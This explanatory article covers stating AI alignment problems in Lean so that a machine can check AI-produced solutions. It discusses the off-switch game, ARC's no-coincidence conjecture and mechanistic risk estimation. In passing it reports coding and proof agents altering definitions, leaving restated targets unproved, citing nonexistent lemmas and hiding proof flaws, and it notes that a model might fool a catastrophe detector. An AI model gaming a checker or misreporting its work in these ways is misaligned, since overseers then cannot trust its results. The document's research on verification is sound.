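# Stating alignment problems so that a machine can check AI-produced solutions

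## What a machine-checkable alignment target is, and why write it early

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to keep those systems open to human control. Most of its questions, such as whether a model is honest or would resist correction, are stated only in ordinary language, and researchers judge one another's answers by reading them. Some researchers want to turn part of this work into machine-checkable targets, which are problems stated so exactly that a program can decide whether a submitted solution satisfies the statement. An AI system could then solve these problems, and people could accept its solutions without trusting the system or following its reasoning.

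*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from an informal list of requirements for corrigibility, which means an AI system's openness to correction. The system must shut down when its operators ask, and it must have no incentive to prevent the shutdown or to press the shutdown button itself. Any successor it builds must also obey shutdown commands. These requirements are clear enough in English, but nobody can prove a theorem about an "incentive" until someone has specified what the system can do, what information it has and what it is trying to achieve.

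The off-switch game, a toy model from the theory of corrigibility, fixes these things. A machine is considering an action that has some value u to a person, and the machine is uncertain what u is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide. The person knows u, allows the action if u is positive and presses the switch if it is not. Acting at once is then worth the average of u over the machine's uncertainty, written E[u]. Waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], because the person blocks every harmful case. So the question of whether the machine has a reason to avoid the switch becomes the question of whether this inequality holds:

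E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The machine loses nothing on average by waiting. The quantity max(u, 0) is never smaller than u or 0, so its average is at least E[u] and at least 0.

A formal statement goes one step further and puts the claim into a language with fixed rules, with nothing left to interpretation. Lean is such a language. It is a proof assistant, which means software in which people and AI systems write statements and proofs and which checks every step. For a finite number of possible situations, the inequality looks like this in Lean:

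```
theorem waiting_is_best {n : ℕ} (p u : Fin n → ℝ)
    (hp : ∀ i, 0 ≤ p i) (hsum : ∑ i, p i = 1) :
    max (∑ i, p i * u i) 0 ≤ ∑ i, p i * max (u i) 0 := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces n situations, each with a probability p and a value u. The second requires the probabilities to be non-negative and add up to one. The third is the inequality. The word "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the solver's only task is to replace it with a proof.

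Even in this small example, the translation leaves out a good deal. The person in the game never misjudges an action or presses the switch by accident. The machine values exactly what the person values and cannot disable the switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a richer game in which the players do not see everything, and it extends its guarantee to agents that create further agents. Its theorems are still about a game, and they cannot establish whether the game resembles a real system, so that has to be judged separately.

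### What Lean checks

Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In an ordinary programming language, if a programmer declares that a function returns a whole number, the compiler rejects a version that returns a word. In Lean, the declared type can also be a theorem, and only a valid proof has that type. Proof objects are long, and people seldom write them by hand. Instead, they write tactics, short commands for steps such as simplifying an expression or splitting a problem into cases, and the tactics generate the object.

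A small core program, the kernel, then checks it. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proof terms, and a theory simple enough that other people can write independent checkers for it. The origin of a proof therefore does not matter. An AI system may guess, search blindly or misunderstand the problem, and the kernel will still reject a proof that contains a wrong step.

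Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary mathematics into Lean automatically, requires a good translation to pass Lean's type check and contain no placeholder such as "sorry". Lean certifies both of these mechanically. The translation must also state exactly the original theorem under the same definitions, with no added assumption and no dropped condition, and the paper relies on a judge to check this.

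A small mistake in a formal statement can make a proof of it useless, even if the kernel accepts the proof. Suppose the second line of the example above had "p i < 0" instead of "0 ≤ p i". No list of negative numbers adds up to one, so the two assumptions would contradict each other, and every conclusion follows from a contradiction. The kernel would accept a proof of the altered theorem, but it would also accept a proof, from the same assumptions, that waiting is always the worst choice. Researchers call the match between a formal statement and its author's meaning faithfulness, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of open problems in Lean, calls a statement that lacks it a misformalization. Such errors are common enough that Lean projects have developed routines for catching them.

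### Theorems, specifications and scored tasks

Machine-checkable targets come in three kinds, which differ in what the solver hands in and in how much an accepted solution guarantees.

One kind of target is a theorem or conjecture for the solver to prove or disprove. *Formal Conjectures*, a project led from Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 such statements, 1,642 of them open research problems, and counts a solution as correct only if the Lean kernel accepts it without forbidden axioms. Some problems ask for a value, such as the smallest number with a certain property, and the solver must supply both the value and a proof that it is correct. A conjecture might also be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof and no amount of computing power could settle it. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about integer sequences, mentions this risk in a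 footnote. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has stated one of its central hopes as a conjecture.

A specification is a formal statement of what a particular system must or must not do, and the solver has to prove that the system complies. Even with a correct proof, the deployed system can misbehave, because the proof is about a mathematical description of it. For this reason, *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which sets out rules for AI agents that do security work, separates what Lean checks, that the theorems follow from the definitions, from the further assumptions needed to apply those theorems to a running system. The paper lists these assumptions, but Lean does not check them. One is that the monitoring hooks catch every relevant action. Anyone relying on such a result therefore has to trust Lean's kernel, the encoded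 definitions and the listed assumptions, but not the AI agent itself.

A scored task doesn't require a proof. The solver submits a program or a mathematical object, and another program runs or measures it and returns a number. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on such targets by writing Python programs, keeping the ones that score well and varying them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems during 2025. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36.

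A solver can use a score to compare imperfect attempts and improve on them, whereas a proof check only passes or fails. For this reason, when Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) built a similar evolutionary search for Lean proofs in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, they had to add a second language model to rank the unfinished attempts by plausibility. But a score gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, because it only measures how a submission did on the cases the scoring program tried, while a proof covers every case in the theorem's statement.

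### Why write the statements first

The idea of using a theorem prover to do alignment research is older than the current provers. *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, a forum post, proposed training a model only on formal proofs. People would type in definitions but no proofs, defining a gradient in terms of limits, limits in terms of the real numbers, and so on down to the axioms of set theory. Computer programs are also mathematical objects, so with a few more definitions the model could work on questions like "Will program X do Y?"

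The post's author then wanted the system to look for short programs about which many short theorems hold, in the hope that some would be instructive designs for AI. The author thought the prover would be fairly safe to question, because its training would have taught it almost nothing about human psychology or its own hardware. The programs it found would not be safe, and the author warned strongly against running them; people should only read them. Readers would have the hard job of separating insights from trivia among the theorems the machine picked. The author suggested filters, such as throwing out any theorem that a copy of the model one tenth the size could prove, but a theorem can be hard to prove without being important.

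*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an undergraduate's post from January 2025, argued that researchers should prepare well-posed questions before AI becomes very good at writing proofs. This was nearly the reverse of a view the author had noticed in AI safety, that theoretical work is promising only if advanced AI is still far away. In formal mathematics, a checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, which gives a model a very clean training signal, so proof-writing should improve faster than most other abilities. For a while, researchers could consult something like a brilliant mathematician on demand, while AI systems were still poor at planning long projects alone. A shortage of well-posed questions would then hold research back.

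The post urged the field to agree on formal definitions in every area that theoretical safety touches, but not to work on the proofs of known theorems. It also recommended a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions for each researcher, so that nobody would spend a week or two thinking of questions once a strong prover appeared. Finally, it recommended formal verification for every theoretical result, because models at the time tended to hide or play down the flaws in proofs they could not finish.

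The January post was wrong to give the field only two to three months to prepare. That period ran out around April 2025, and Quanta Magazine puts the tipping point in July, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those are contest puzzles with known answers, and research mathematics took longer. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, models solved over half of ten research-level questions, with varying amounts of human help. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that their Lean-based system, AlphaProof Nexus, had settled 9 of 353 open problems from the list of the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. That was sixteen months after the post, longer than its estimate but shorter than the several years that one commenter had said the period could easily last.

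The direction of the forecast has held up much better. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's agents had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines of code, in 11 days in September. It added that the company could now do the same in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. About a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI announced on October 6 also came with formal proofs. The 11-day Fermat project does count against the post's description of strong provers that cannot yet carry out long projects, since the two abilities seem to have arrived close together.

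If proofs are this easy to produce, a field with a stock of clear problem statements can use the new systems at once. Alignment theory did not build that stock in time. When a reader of *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* asked in the comments about the question bank, the author replied that it did not exist because the language for asking the questions did not exist. Nobody in the Lean community had formalized most of the objects the author needed, among them probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (situations in a game where no player gains by changing strategy alone). The author started a project to formalize them, but it grew too large for one person, and the author went back to university when the winter break ended. This is a fair argument for starting early, because writing a question down took far more preparation than the post had allowed for, and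 a prover does not help much until the definitions exist. The nonprofit Resolution has since made plans to automate alignment theory.

Formal statements may be unnecessary if AI systems, or people with AI assistance, can tell good informal research from bad. The best direct evidence is from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear.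 These rules left 92 pairs.

Other researchers agreed with those labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave a proposal too much credit for answering the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents.

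With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model is about ten points either way, so the ranking among models means little. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search, so neither side had given a considered opinion. The objection seems reasonable, and more effort might raise both figures. The most relevant figure for formal targets is how often researchers agreed with one another's preferences. Before the discussions and the filtering, they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Even a model that matched the experts perfectly would therefore be matching an unreliable standard on ordinary proposals.

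Formal targets let people examine a short statement carefully before the work begins, which is easier than judging many finished papers afterwards. They do not remove this problem, because somebody still has to decide which conjecture is worth stating, and that takes the same sort of judgment.

Another reason to have people write the statements before any AI system starts on them is that a system that controls both the statement and the proof can make its job easier by changing the statement. In *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding request on Manifund, a mathematician reports having seen the coding agent Claude Code occasionally change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. Tsoukalas and colleagues saw a related problem in their failed runs. Their agent often restated the target in slightly different words as a helper lemma and left that lemma unproved,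 even when told not to. It also relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as established results.

The Manifund proposal's remedy is for a person to write the definitions and theorem statements without AI help, and for AI systems to write most of the proofs. Lean's comparator tool enforces this split. Someone writes the statement in a trusted environment, and the comparator takes that file and the submitted proof. It builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, runs it through the kernel again and, according to Lean's manual, checks that the theorem proved is the one in the original file. The manual recommends this level of care only for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI".

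Mathematics has already benefited from statements written before their solutions. In 2026 several major results were announced in quick succession, and *Formal Conjectures* already held vetted statements for some of them. Formal proofs of those statements confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time also used the collection's statement, changing only notation and other details of presentation. Because the statements already existed, nobody had to wonder whether the solver had adjusted the question to fit the answer. Alignment theory has no collection of comparable size, and the mathematician behind the Manifund proposal concedes that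 the field lacks good definitions more than it lacks proofs.

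## The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture

Mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), Timothy Gowers asked what justifies this confidence, using π as one example. Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that every digit and string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as in a random sequence. When Gowers wrote, nobody could even rule out that all the digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. But he argued that any bias would need a reason, and that for almost every reason he could imagine, the bias would show up within the first million digits. By 2023, computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits with no sign of bias.

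The general rule, which Gowers called the no-coincidence principle, is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. For example, the number e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to twelve decimal places. The reason, which comes from number theory, is that it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are whole numbers and whose other terms are tiny. Gowers applied the principle only to sufficiently natural statements, and he did not require the reason to be a proof.

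The Alignment Research Center's plan for understanding neural networks depends on something like this principle. A trained network such as GPT-4 predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights, and the Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* treats this as surprising and in need of explanation. The Center wants to find the structure in the weights that accounts for all of the good performance. Algorithms would use this explanation, for example to estimate the risk of a rare failure or to flag an output that the network produced by an unusual mechanism, so people would not have to understand it. If networks could perform well for no reason, these algorithms would have no explanation to use. Some researchers the Center consulted doubted that such explanations always exist, and the claim was too vague to argue about, so the Center wrote a formal version.

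### Reasons that are not proofs

The Center had already tried to define this kind of reason in general. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied heuristic arguments in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. These arguments consist of valid deductions plus one kind of default guess, which is that the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y when nothing is known about how the quantities X and Y are related.

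The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, there are about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N, and infinitely many in total. Further arguments can overturn this kind of estimate. For example, the same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For twin primes, the known corrections partly cancel, and together they raise the estimate by about 30%.

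Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would do for such arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. It would take a quantity and any set of arguments about it and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker returns no result until it receives a valid proof. They listed six properties for a good estimator. It should give a constant its own value, and its guess for X + Y should be the sum of its guesses for X and Y. A proof that X is at least 0 should be able to keep the guess for X from falling below 0. Irrelevant arguments should not change a guess, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. Where the arguments give no sign that X and Y are related, the guess for XY should be the product of the separate guesses.

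Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They proposed testing estimators on boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and similar gates acting on bits. One simple method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. For one small circuit with three input bits, it estimates that the output is 1 for 30/64 of the possible inputs. The true share is 16/64, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. A more elaborate estimator takes advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. Christiano and colleagues also had no definition of a spurious argument, although a good estimator must reject spurious arguments as well as accept sound ones.

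The no-coincidence conjecture asks for much less. It concerns a single yes-or-no property of circuits, and it allows some mistakes.

### The statement

The conjecture is about reversible circuits. Each gate in such a circuit permutes the possible values of its bits, so two different inputs never give the same output. A circuit C takes 3n bits to 3n bits, and it has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verification algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of bits w, the advice string. V runs in polynomial time, which means that some fixed power of the size of its input bounds the number of steps. It also meets two conditions:

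- For every C with property P, there is an advice string w, of a length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such w exists.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence, and the advice string describes the reason for it. For example, a circuit of 3n parallel NOT gates flips every bit, so any input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones, and P holds. The advice string only has to describe this pattern.

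For n = 10, the circuits act on 30 bits. The relevant inputs have zeros in the last ten places and anything in the other twenty, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 of them. If C behaves like a random permutation, each has a chance of 1/1024 of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is

(1 − 1/1024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1024)

or about one in 10^445. For general n it is about e^(−2^n).

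At n = 10, there are so many circuits that some could have P by luck. The Center suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 8! = 40,320 permutations of the three-bit strings. For n = 10, where the circuits act on 30 bits, that gives more than 10^4,600 ways to choose the gates. But as n increases, the chance that a random circuit has P shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. At n = 20 the chance is about e^(−1,000,000) and there are fewer than e^(200,000) circuits, so luck no longer plausibly explains any circuit with P.

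These estimates assume that random reversible circuits, which Gowers introduced in 1996, behave like random permutations. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves part of this assumption. For any k inputs, a random circuit of moderate depth gives outputs that are almost exactly as random as those of a true random permutation. The required depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits and to the square of k. Property P involves 2^(2n) inputs at once, far too many for a theorem like this to cover with circuits of polynomial size. The figure e^(−2^n) is also too low to be literally right, since the circuit of NOT gates has P and there are only exponentially many circuits of a given polynomial size. But a standard variance argument requires only that pairs of outputs be random, and it shows that at most about one circuit in 2^n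 has P, which is far below 1% for large n.

### Two drafts that failed

The Center published its earlier drafts of the conjecture and its reasons for dropping them. This is the best record in alignment theory of researchers repairing a formal statement. Before the version about circuits, the Center tried one about counting triangles in random graphs, but the no-coincidence principle turned out to be true there for an uninteresting reason.

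The first circuit draft used circuits that map n bits to a single bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But ordinary random circuits do not behave like random functions, and in some of the most natural models a deep circuit nearly always gives the same output whatever the input. A circuit that always outputs 1 is not an outrageous coincidence if a large share of circuits do so.

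Even with a better choice of random circuits, V would not have needed advice, because it could have run C on twenty random inputs and accepted if every output was 1. Every circuit that always outputs 1 passes this test, while a circuit that behaves like a random function passes about one time in a million. The conjecture would have been true, but its proof would not have involved explanations.

In the next draft, the circuits mapped 2n bits to n bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer worked as a test, because a circuit that behaves like a random function outputs all zeros for only about one input in 2^n. For n = 100, no computer could run enough inputs to expect to see that output once, so failing to see it would not be evidence of the coincidence. But ordinary random circuits still tended to give the same output for every input, and such a circuit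 never outputs all zeros unless that is its one output.

Reversible gates prevent this collapse, because a circuit built from them never sends two inputs to the same output. The final version keeps the proportions of the previous draft. It fixes n of the 3n input bits at zero, leaving 2n free, and P depends only on the last n bits of the output. The Center's researchers would want to revise the conjecture again if someone found a clever sampling method that made this version trivial.

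### The link to NP and coNP

A single input can show that a circuit lacks P, because anyone can run the circuit on it and check the output. Such an input is a certificate, an object that settles the question and is easy to check, though it may be hard to find. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one, so deciding whether a circuit has P is in coNP. A "yes" has no obvious short certificate, because it is a claim about all 2^(2n) relevant inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different, which would mean that for some problems in coNP, not every "yes" has a short certificate.

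The Center shows that deciding P is as hard as any problem in coNP by a reduction, a way of rewriting one problem as another. It starts from circuit satisfiability, the question of whether a given circuit C with n input bits and one output bit ever outputs 1. Split 3n bits into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each, and define a new circuit C′ as follows, where z̄ is z with every bit flipped:

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if C(x) = 1

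C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄) if C(x) = 0

C′ is reversible, because applying it twice restores the input. When an input ends in n zeros, z is all zeros. If C(x) = 1, the output equals the input, so it also ends in n zeros and P fails. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones, which does not violate P. P therefore holds for C′ exactly when C(x) = 0 for every x, that is, when C is unsatisfiable.

In the Center's post, the footnote with this reduction has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable". Unsatisfiability is among the hardest problems in coNP, as satisfiability is in NP, so the corrected reduction supports the post's claim that deciding P is coNP-hard. Readers can easily miss a slip like this, but Lean would have rejected any attempted proof of the footnote's version.

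If V made no mistakes and accepted only circuits with P, its advice strings would be certificates for "yes". Every problem in coNP would then have such certificates, and NP would equal coNP, which the Center's researchers do not believe. Their conjecture is weaker because it allows V to wrongly accept a small share of random circuits, and they think this makes a great difference.

One of their examples shows how V could use the allowance. A circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits without any discernible pattern. Only 2^n different cases matter, each with a 1/2^n chance of ending in n zeros, so P holds with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. If P does hold, it holds by luck and may have no short proof. V can accept every circuit of this shape, given an advice string that shows the first n bits never change. It will be wrong about 63% of them, but random circuits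 almost never have this shape. V therefore only has to recognize that a circuit is unusual in a way that could make P hold.

### What a solver could submit

The Center thinks there is probably no proof that an algorithm V meets both conditions, although V with such a proof would be the obvious submission. If the conjecture is true, the Center expects it to be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has P by sheer luck and has no structure for an advice string to describe. Such a circuit is extremely improbable, but a proof would have to exclude it.

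Lean could check a refutation if someone found one, but it would be a very large result. If NP equals coNP, then an error-free V exists and the conjecture holds. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, as De Bona, in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025), pointed out. It would follow that P ≠ NP, which is the most famous open problem in computer science. (In that formula, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and has nothing to do with the property of circuits.)

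The remaining possibility is a V that people accept without a proof. The Center's researchers think they could realistically find a specific V that very probably works. Testing it would be laborious. For the first condition, testers could build circuits with P in many ways and look for advice that makes V accept each one. The second condition is harder to test because it says that no advice string makes V accept a typical random circuit, and there are exponentially many strings. Testers could use strong solvers to search for advice that makes V accept random circuits. If the solvers kept failing, that would be the same kind of evidence people have for the security of an unbroken encryption scheme. In the Center's own experiments, small circuits with P had obvious structure, but this may not hold for large ones.

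As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof, a refutation or a Lean version of the conjecture. A Lean version would need a definition of polynomial time, and *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* lists computational complexity among the subjects missing from Lean. It would also have to specify the distribution of random circuits, which the post does only in a footnote, and limit the 99% condition to large n, because the condition fails for n = 1. In that case, the suggested random circuit is a single gate, and P holds if all four inputs that end in 0 give outputs that end in 1. This is true of 576 of the 40,320 possible gates, or 1 in 70. V must accept these, so it accepts more than 1% of circuits. A solver could therefore refute a Lean version that covered every n without learning anything about explanations.

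The Center's post acknowledges that the conjecture could have deeper problems of this kind. It might be "false for unsatisfying reasons", meaning reasons unrelated to whether circuits have explanations. The Center's researchers think it is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons, as the first circuit draft nearly was. A sampling trick might still work, or V might rely on advice that describes no structure in the circuit. An AI system asked only to satisfy the formal statement could submit such a V as a complete solution without bringing the Center any closer to explaining a neural network.

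### Raising the 99%

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and De Bona's result concerns whether the conjecture implies the same claim with a higher figure. The method has V check each circuit in two forms. Deciding whether V wrongly accepts a circuit is a problem in NP, because an advice string that V accepts and an input that violates P together make a certificate. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a fast procedure f can turn any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when V wrongly accepts C.

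The new verifier requires advice for both C and f(C). If C has P, then f(C) has P too, and suitable advice exists for both. If V wrongly accepts C, then f(C) also lacks P, and V can still reject f(C).

This helps only if V rejects the circuits that f produces reasonably often. The procedure f might turn every wrongly accepted circuit into another circuit that V wrongly accepts. De Bona therefore assumes Reduction-Regularity, which roughly means that for a suitable f, V rejects at least a fixed share δ of these new circuits. One round then cuts the error from 1% to at most 1% × (1 − δ), and m rounds cut it to at most 1% × (1 − δ)^m. With δ = 1/2, ten rounds would bring it down to about one in 100,000. However, the advice gets longer and V gets slower. If ε is the error that remains, De Bona's upper bounds on the advice length and V's running time both grow exponentially in 1/ε.

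De Bona finds the assumption quite reasonable and is inclined to think that the conjecture is false. Two of the Center's researchers replied to the post. One did not see why Reduction-Regularity should be true, and also found the amplified conjecture plausible with that much overhead. Even a proof of the amplification without any extra assumption would therefore not much reduce this researcher's confidence in the original conjecture. The other pointed out that if the overhead grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), NP would equal coNP, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size and V's error rate could be made too small to allow even one mistake. The amplification would count strongly against the conjecture only if someone could keep the overhead that low, and De Bona admitted that the assumptions needed for this are optimistic.

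### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks that could replace reversible circuits. The networks' outputs for different inputs had to be nearly independent. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they showed that this requires a nonlinear activation function (the function each artificial neuron applies to its input) whose average over normally distributed inputs is zero. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets them only after it is shifted down by 1/√(2π). Without the shift, a ReLU network's outputs for different inputs become more alike with every layer, which is much the same fault that ordinary random circuits had in the Center's drafts.

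Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. Property P now holds when none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. The two conditions on V stay the same. They took no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As printed, however, P is not rare in this version. Each entry of the output is negative half the time, so a given input produces an all-negative output with probability 1/2^n. With 2^n inputs, a network has one such output on average. If the outputs behave independently, about 1/e of networks, or 37%, have no such output and therefore have P. V has to accept all of these, so it cannot reject 99% of networks. The circuit version avoids this problem because it has 2^(2n) relevant inputs for n output bits.

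Letting P concern only the first n/2 entries of the output would be enough. For n = 20, there would then be 1,048,576 inputs with a chance of 1/1024 each, as in the circuit example. Even then, the network version would have weaker support than the original. The dependence between outputs is exponentially small for reversible circuits of polynomial size, but Dunbar and Aaronson showed only that it is polynomially small for networks. They think anything better may require exponentially wide networks.

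### What an answer would change

If the conjecture is true and someone finds a good V, Dunbar and Aaronson would take this as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, they would expect unexplainable circuits to be common, including inside AI models. The Center has written that if the conjecture were refuted, it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and start a new line of research.

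Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an advice string exists and gives no method for finding one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains why this gap is serious. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except its input-output behaviour. If a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, an explanation might exist, but nobody could recover it from the weights.

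The Center therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it appears. It would then give this structure as advice to mechanistic estimators, algorithms that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. The researcher concedes that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The researcher would consider good toy examples a major success and continued failure to find them "a huge red flag".

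## The Alignment Research Center's estimation problems and public contest

The Alignment Research Center wants mechanistic estimators mainly so that developers can estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for a test in which it does. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Center, describes a simple training scheme that needs such estimates. A detector reads each of the model's outputs and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. One process searches for the kinds of input that make a catastrophe most likely, while another adjusts the model to make a catastrophe less likely. Both processes need the probability of a catastrophe, and random testing is a very slow way to estimate a small probability. A clever enough model might also fool the detector, but the post mostly doesn't address that problem.

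Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Seeing one catastrophe just by running the model would take about 10^18 random inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate the probability of each separately, using about a million inputs per condition, and multiply the results, for a total of about 3 million inputs. But multiplying assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

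The Center expects the explanation of such structure in a large network to be written in a formal language, and perhaps to be as long and unreadable as the list of weights.

### The matching sampling principle

The Center's main hope, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as random sampling in the same time. Michael Winer gives an average-case form of it in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026). This form concerns networks with random weights. Write M_θ(x) for the output of a network with weights θ on the input x. If someone runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The principle states that for every architecture and every N, some mechanistic estimator G has an error no larger than this, on average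 over the random weights:

average over θ of (G(θ) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ (1/N) × average over θ of Var[M_θ(x)]

G may take at most as long as N runs of the network, up to a constant factor. With N = 10,000, its error must be at most about 1% of the output's standard deviation.

Trained networks are not random, so a stronger form of the principle also gives G a short explanation of the particular network. The Center's first draft had a loophole, because the explanation could state the average output and G could copy it. In the corrected version, the network takes a second input, the context, and one explanation must work for all contexts. G's error is averaged over random contexts, and a short explanation cannot contain a separate answer for each. A further version requires an algorithm that produces the explanation during training, in time proportional to the training time. The Center would accept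 doubling the resources used for training as a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

The argument for the principle resembles the one for the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of its inputs, although a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 inputs. As in that conjecture, some structure should account for the difference. Several gates may share inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or only the first ten bits may affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only has to specify the ten bits, and G can try all the combinations.

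The word "mechanistic" is essential to the statement because sampling would otherwise satisfy it trivially. A mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. The mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, which corrects the prediction only for the 100 inputs tested. It could rise to 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

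### Cumulant propagation

The Center's best-developed estimator works on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. It uses cumulant propagation, which starts from the known distribution of the inputs and summarizes the distribution at each layer in turn by calculating its cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

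Take two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard normal distribution, and a first layer that computes

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

z₂ = x₁

Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. ReLU then sets any negative values to zero, giving h₁ and h₂. For a standard normal variable, the mean after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and the variance is about 0.341. The covariance of h₁ and h₂ comes to about 0.180. If the next layer computes y = 2h₁ − h₂, then

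mean of y = 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399

variance of y = 4 × 0.341 + 0.341 − 4 × 0.180 ≈ 0.99

If y is the network's output, the job is done, and 0.399 is exact apart from rounding. Nobody had to run the network.

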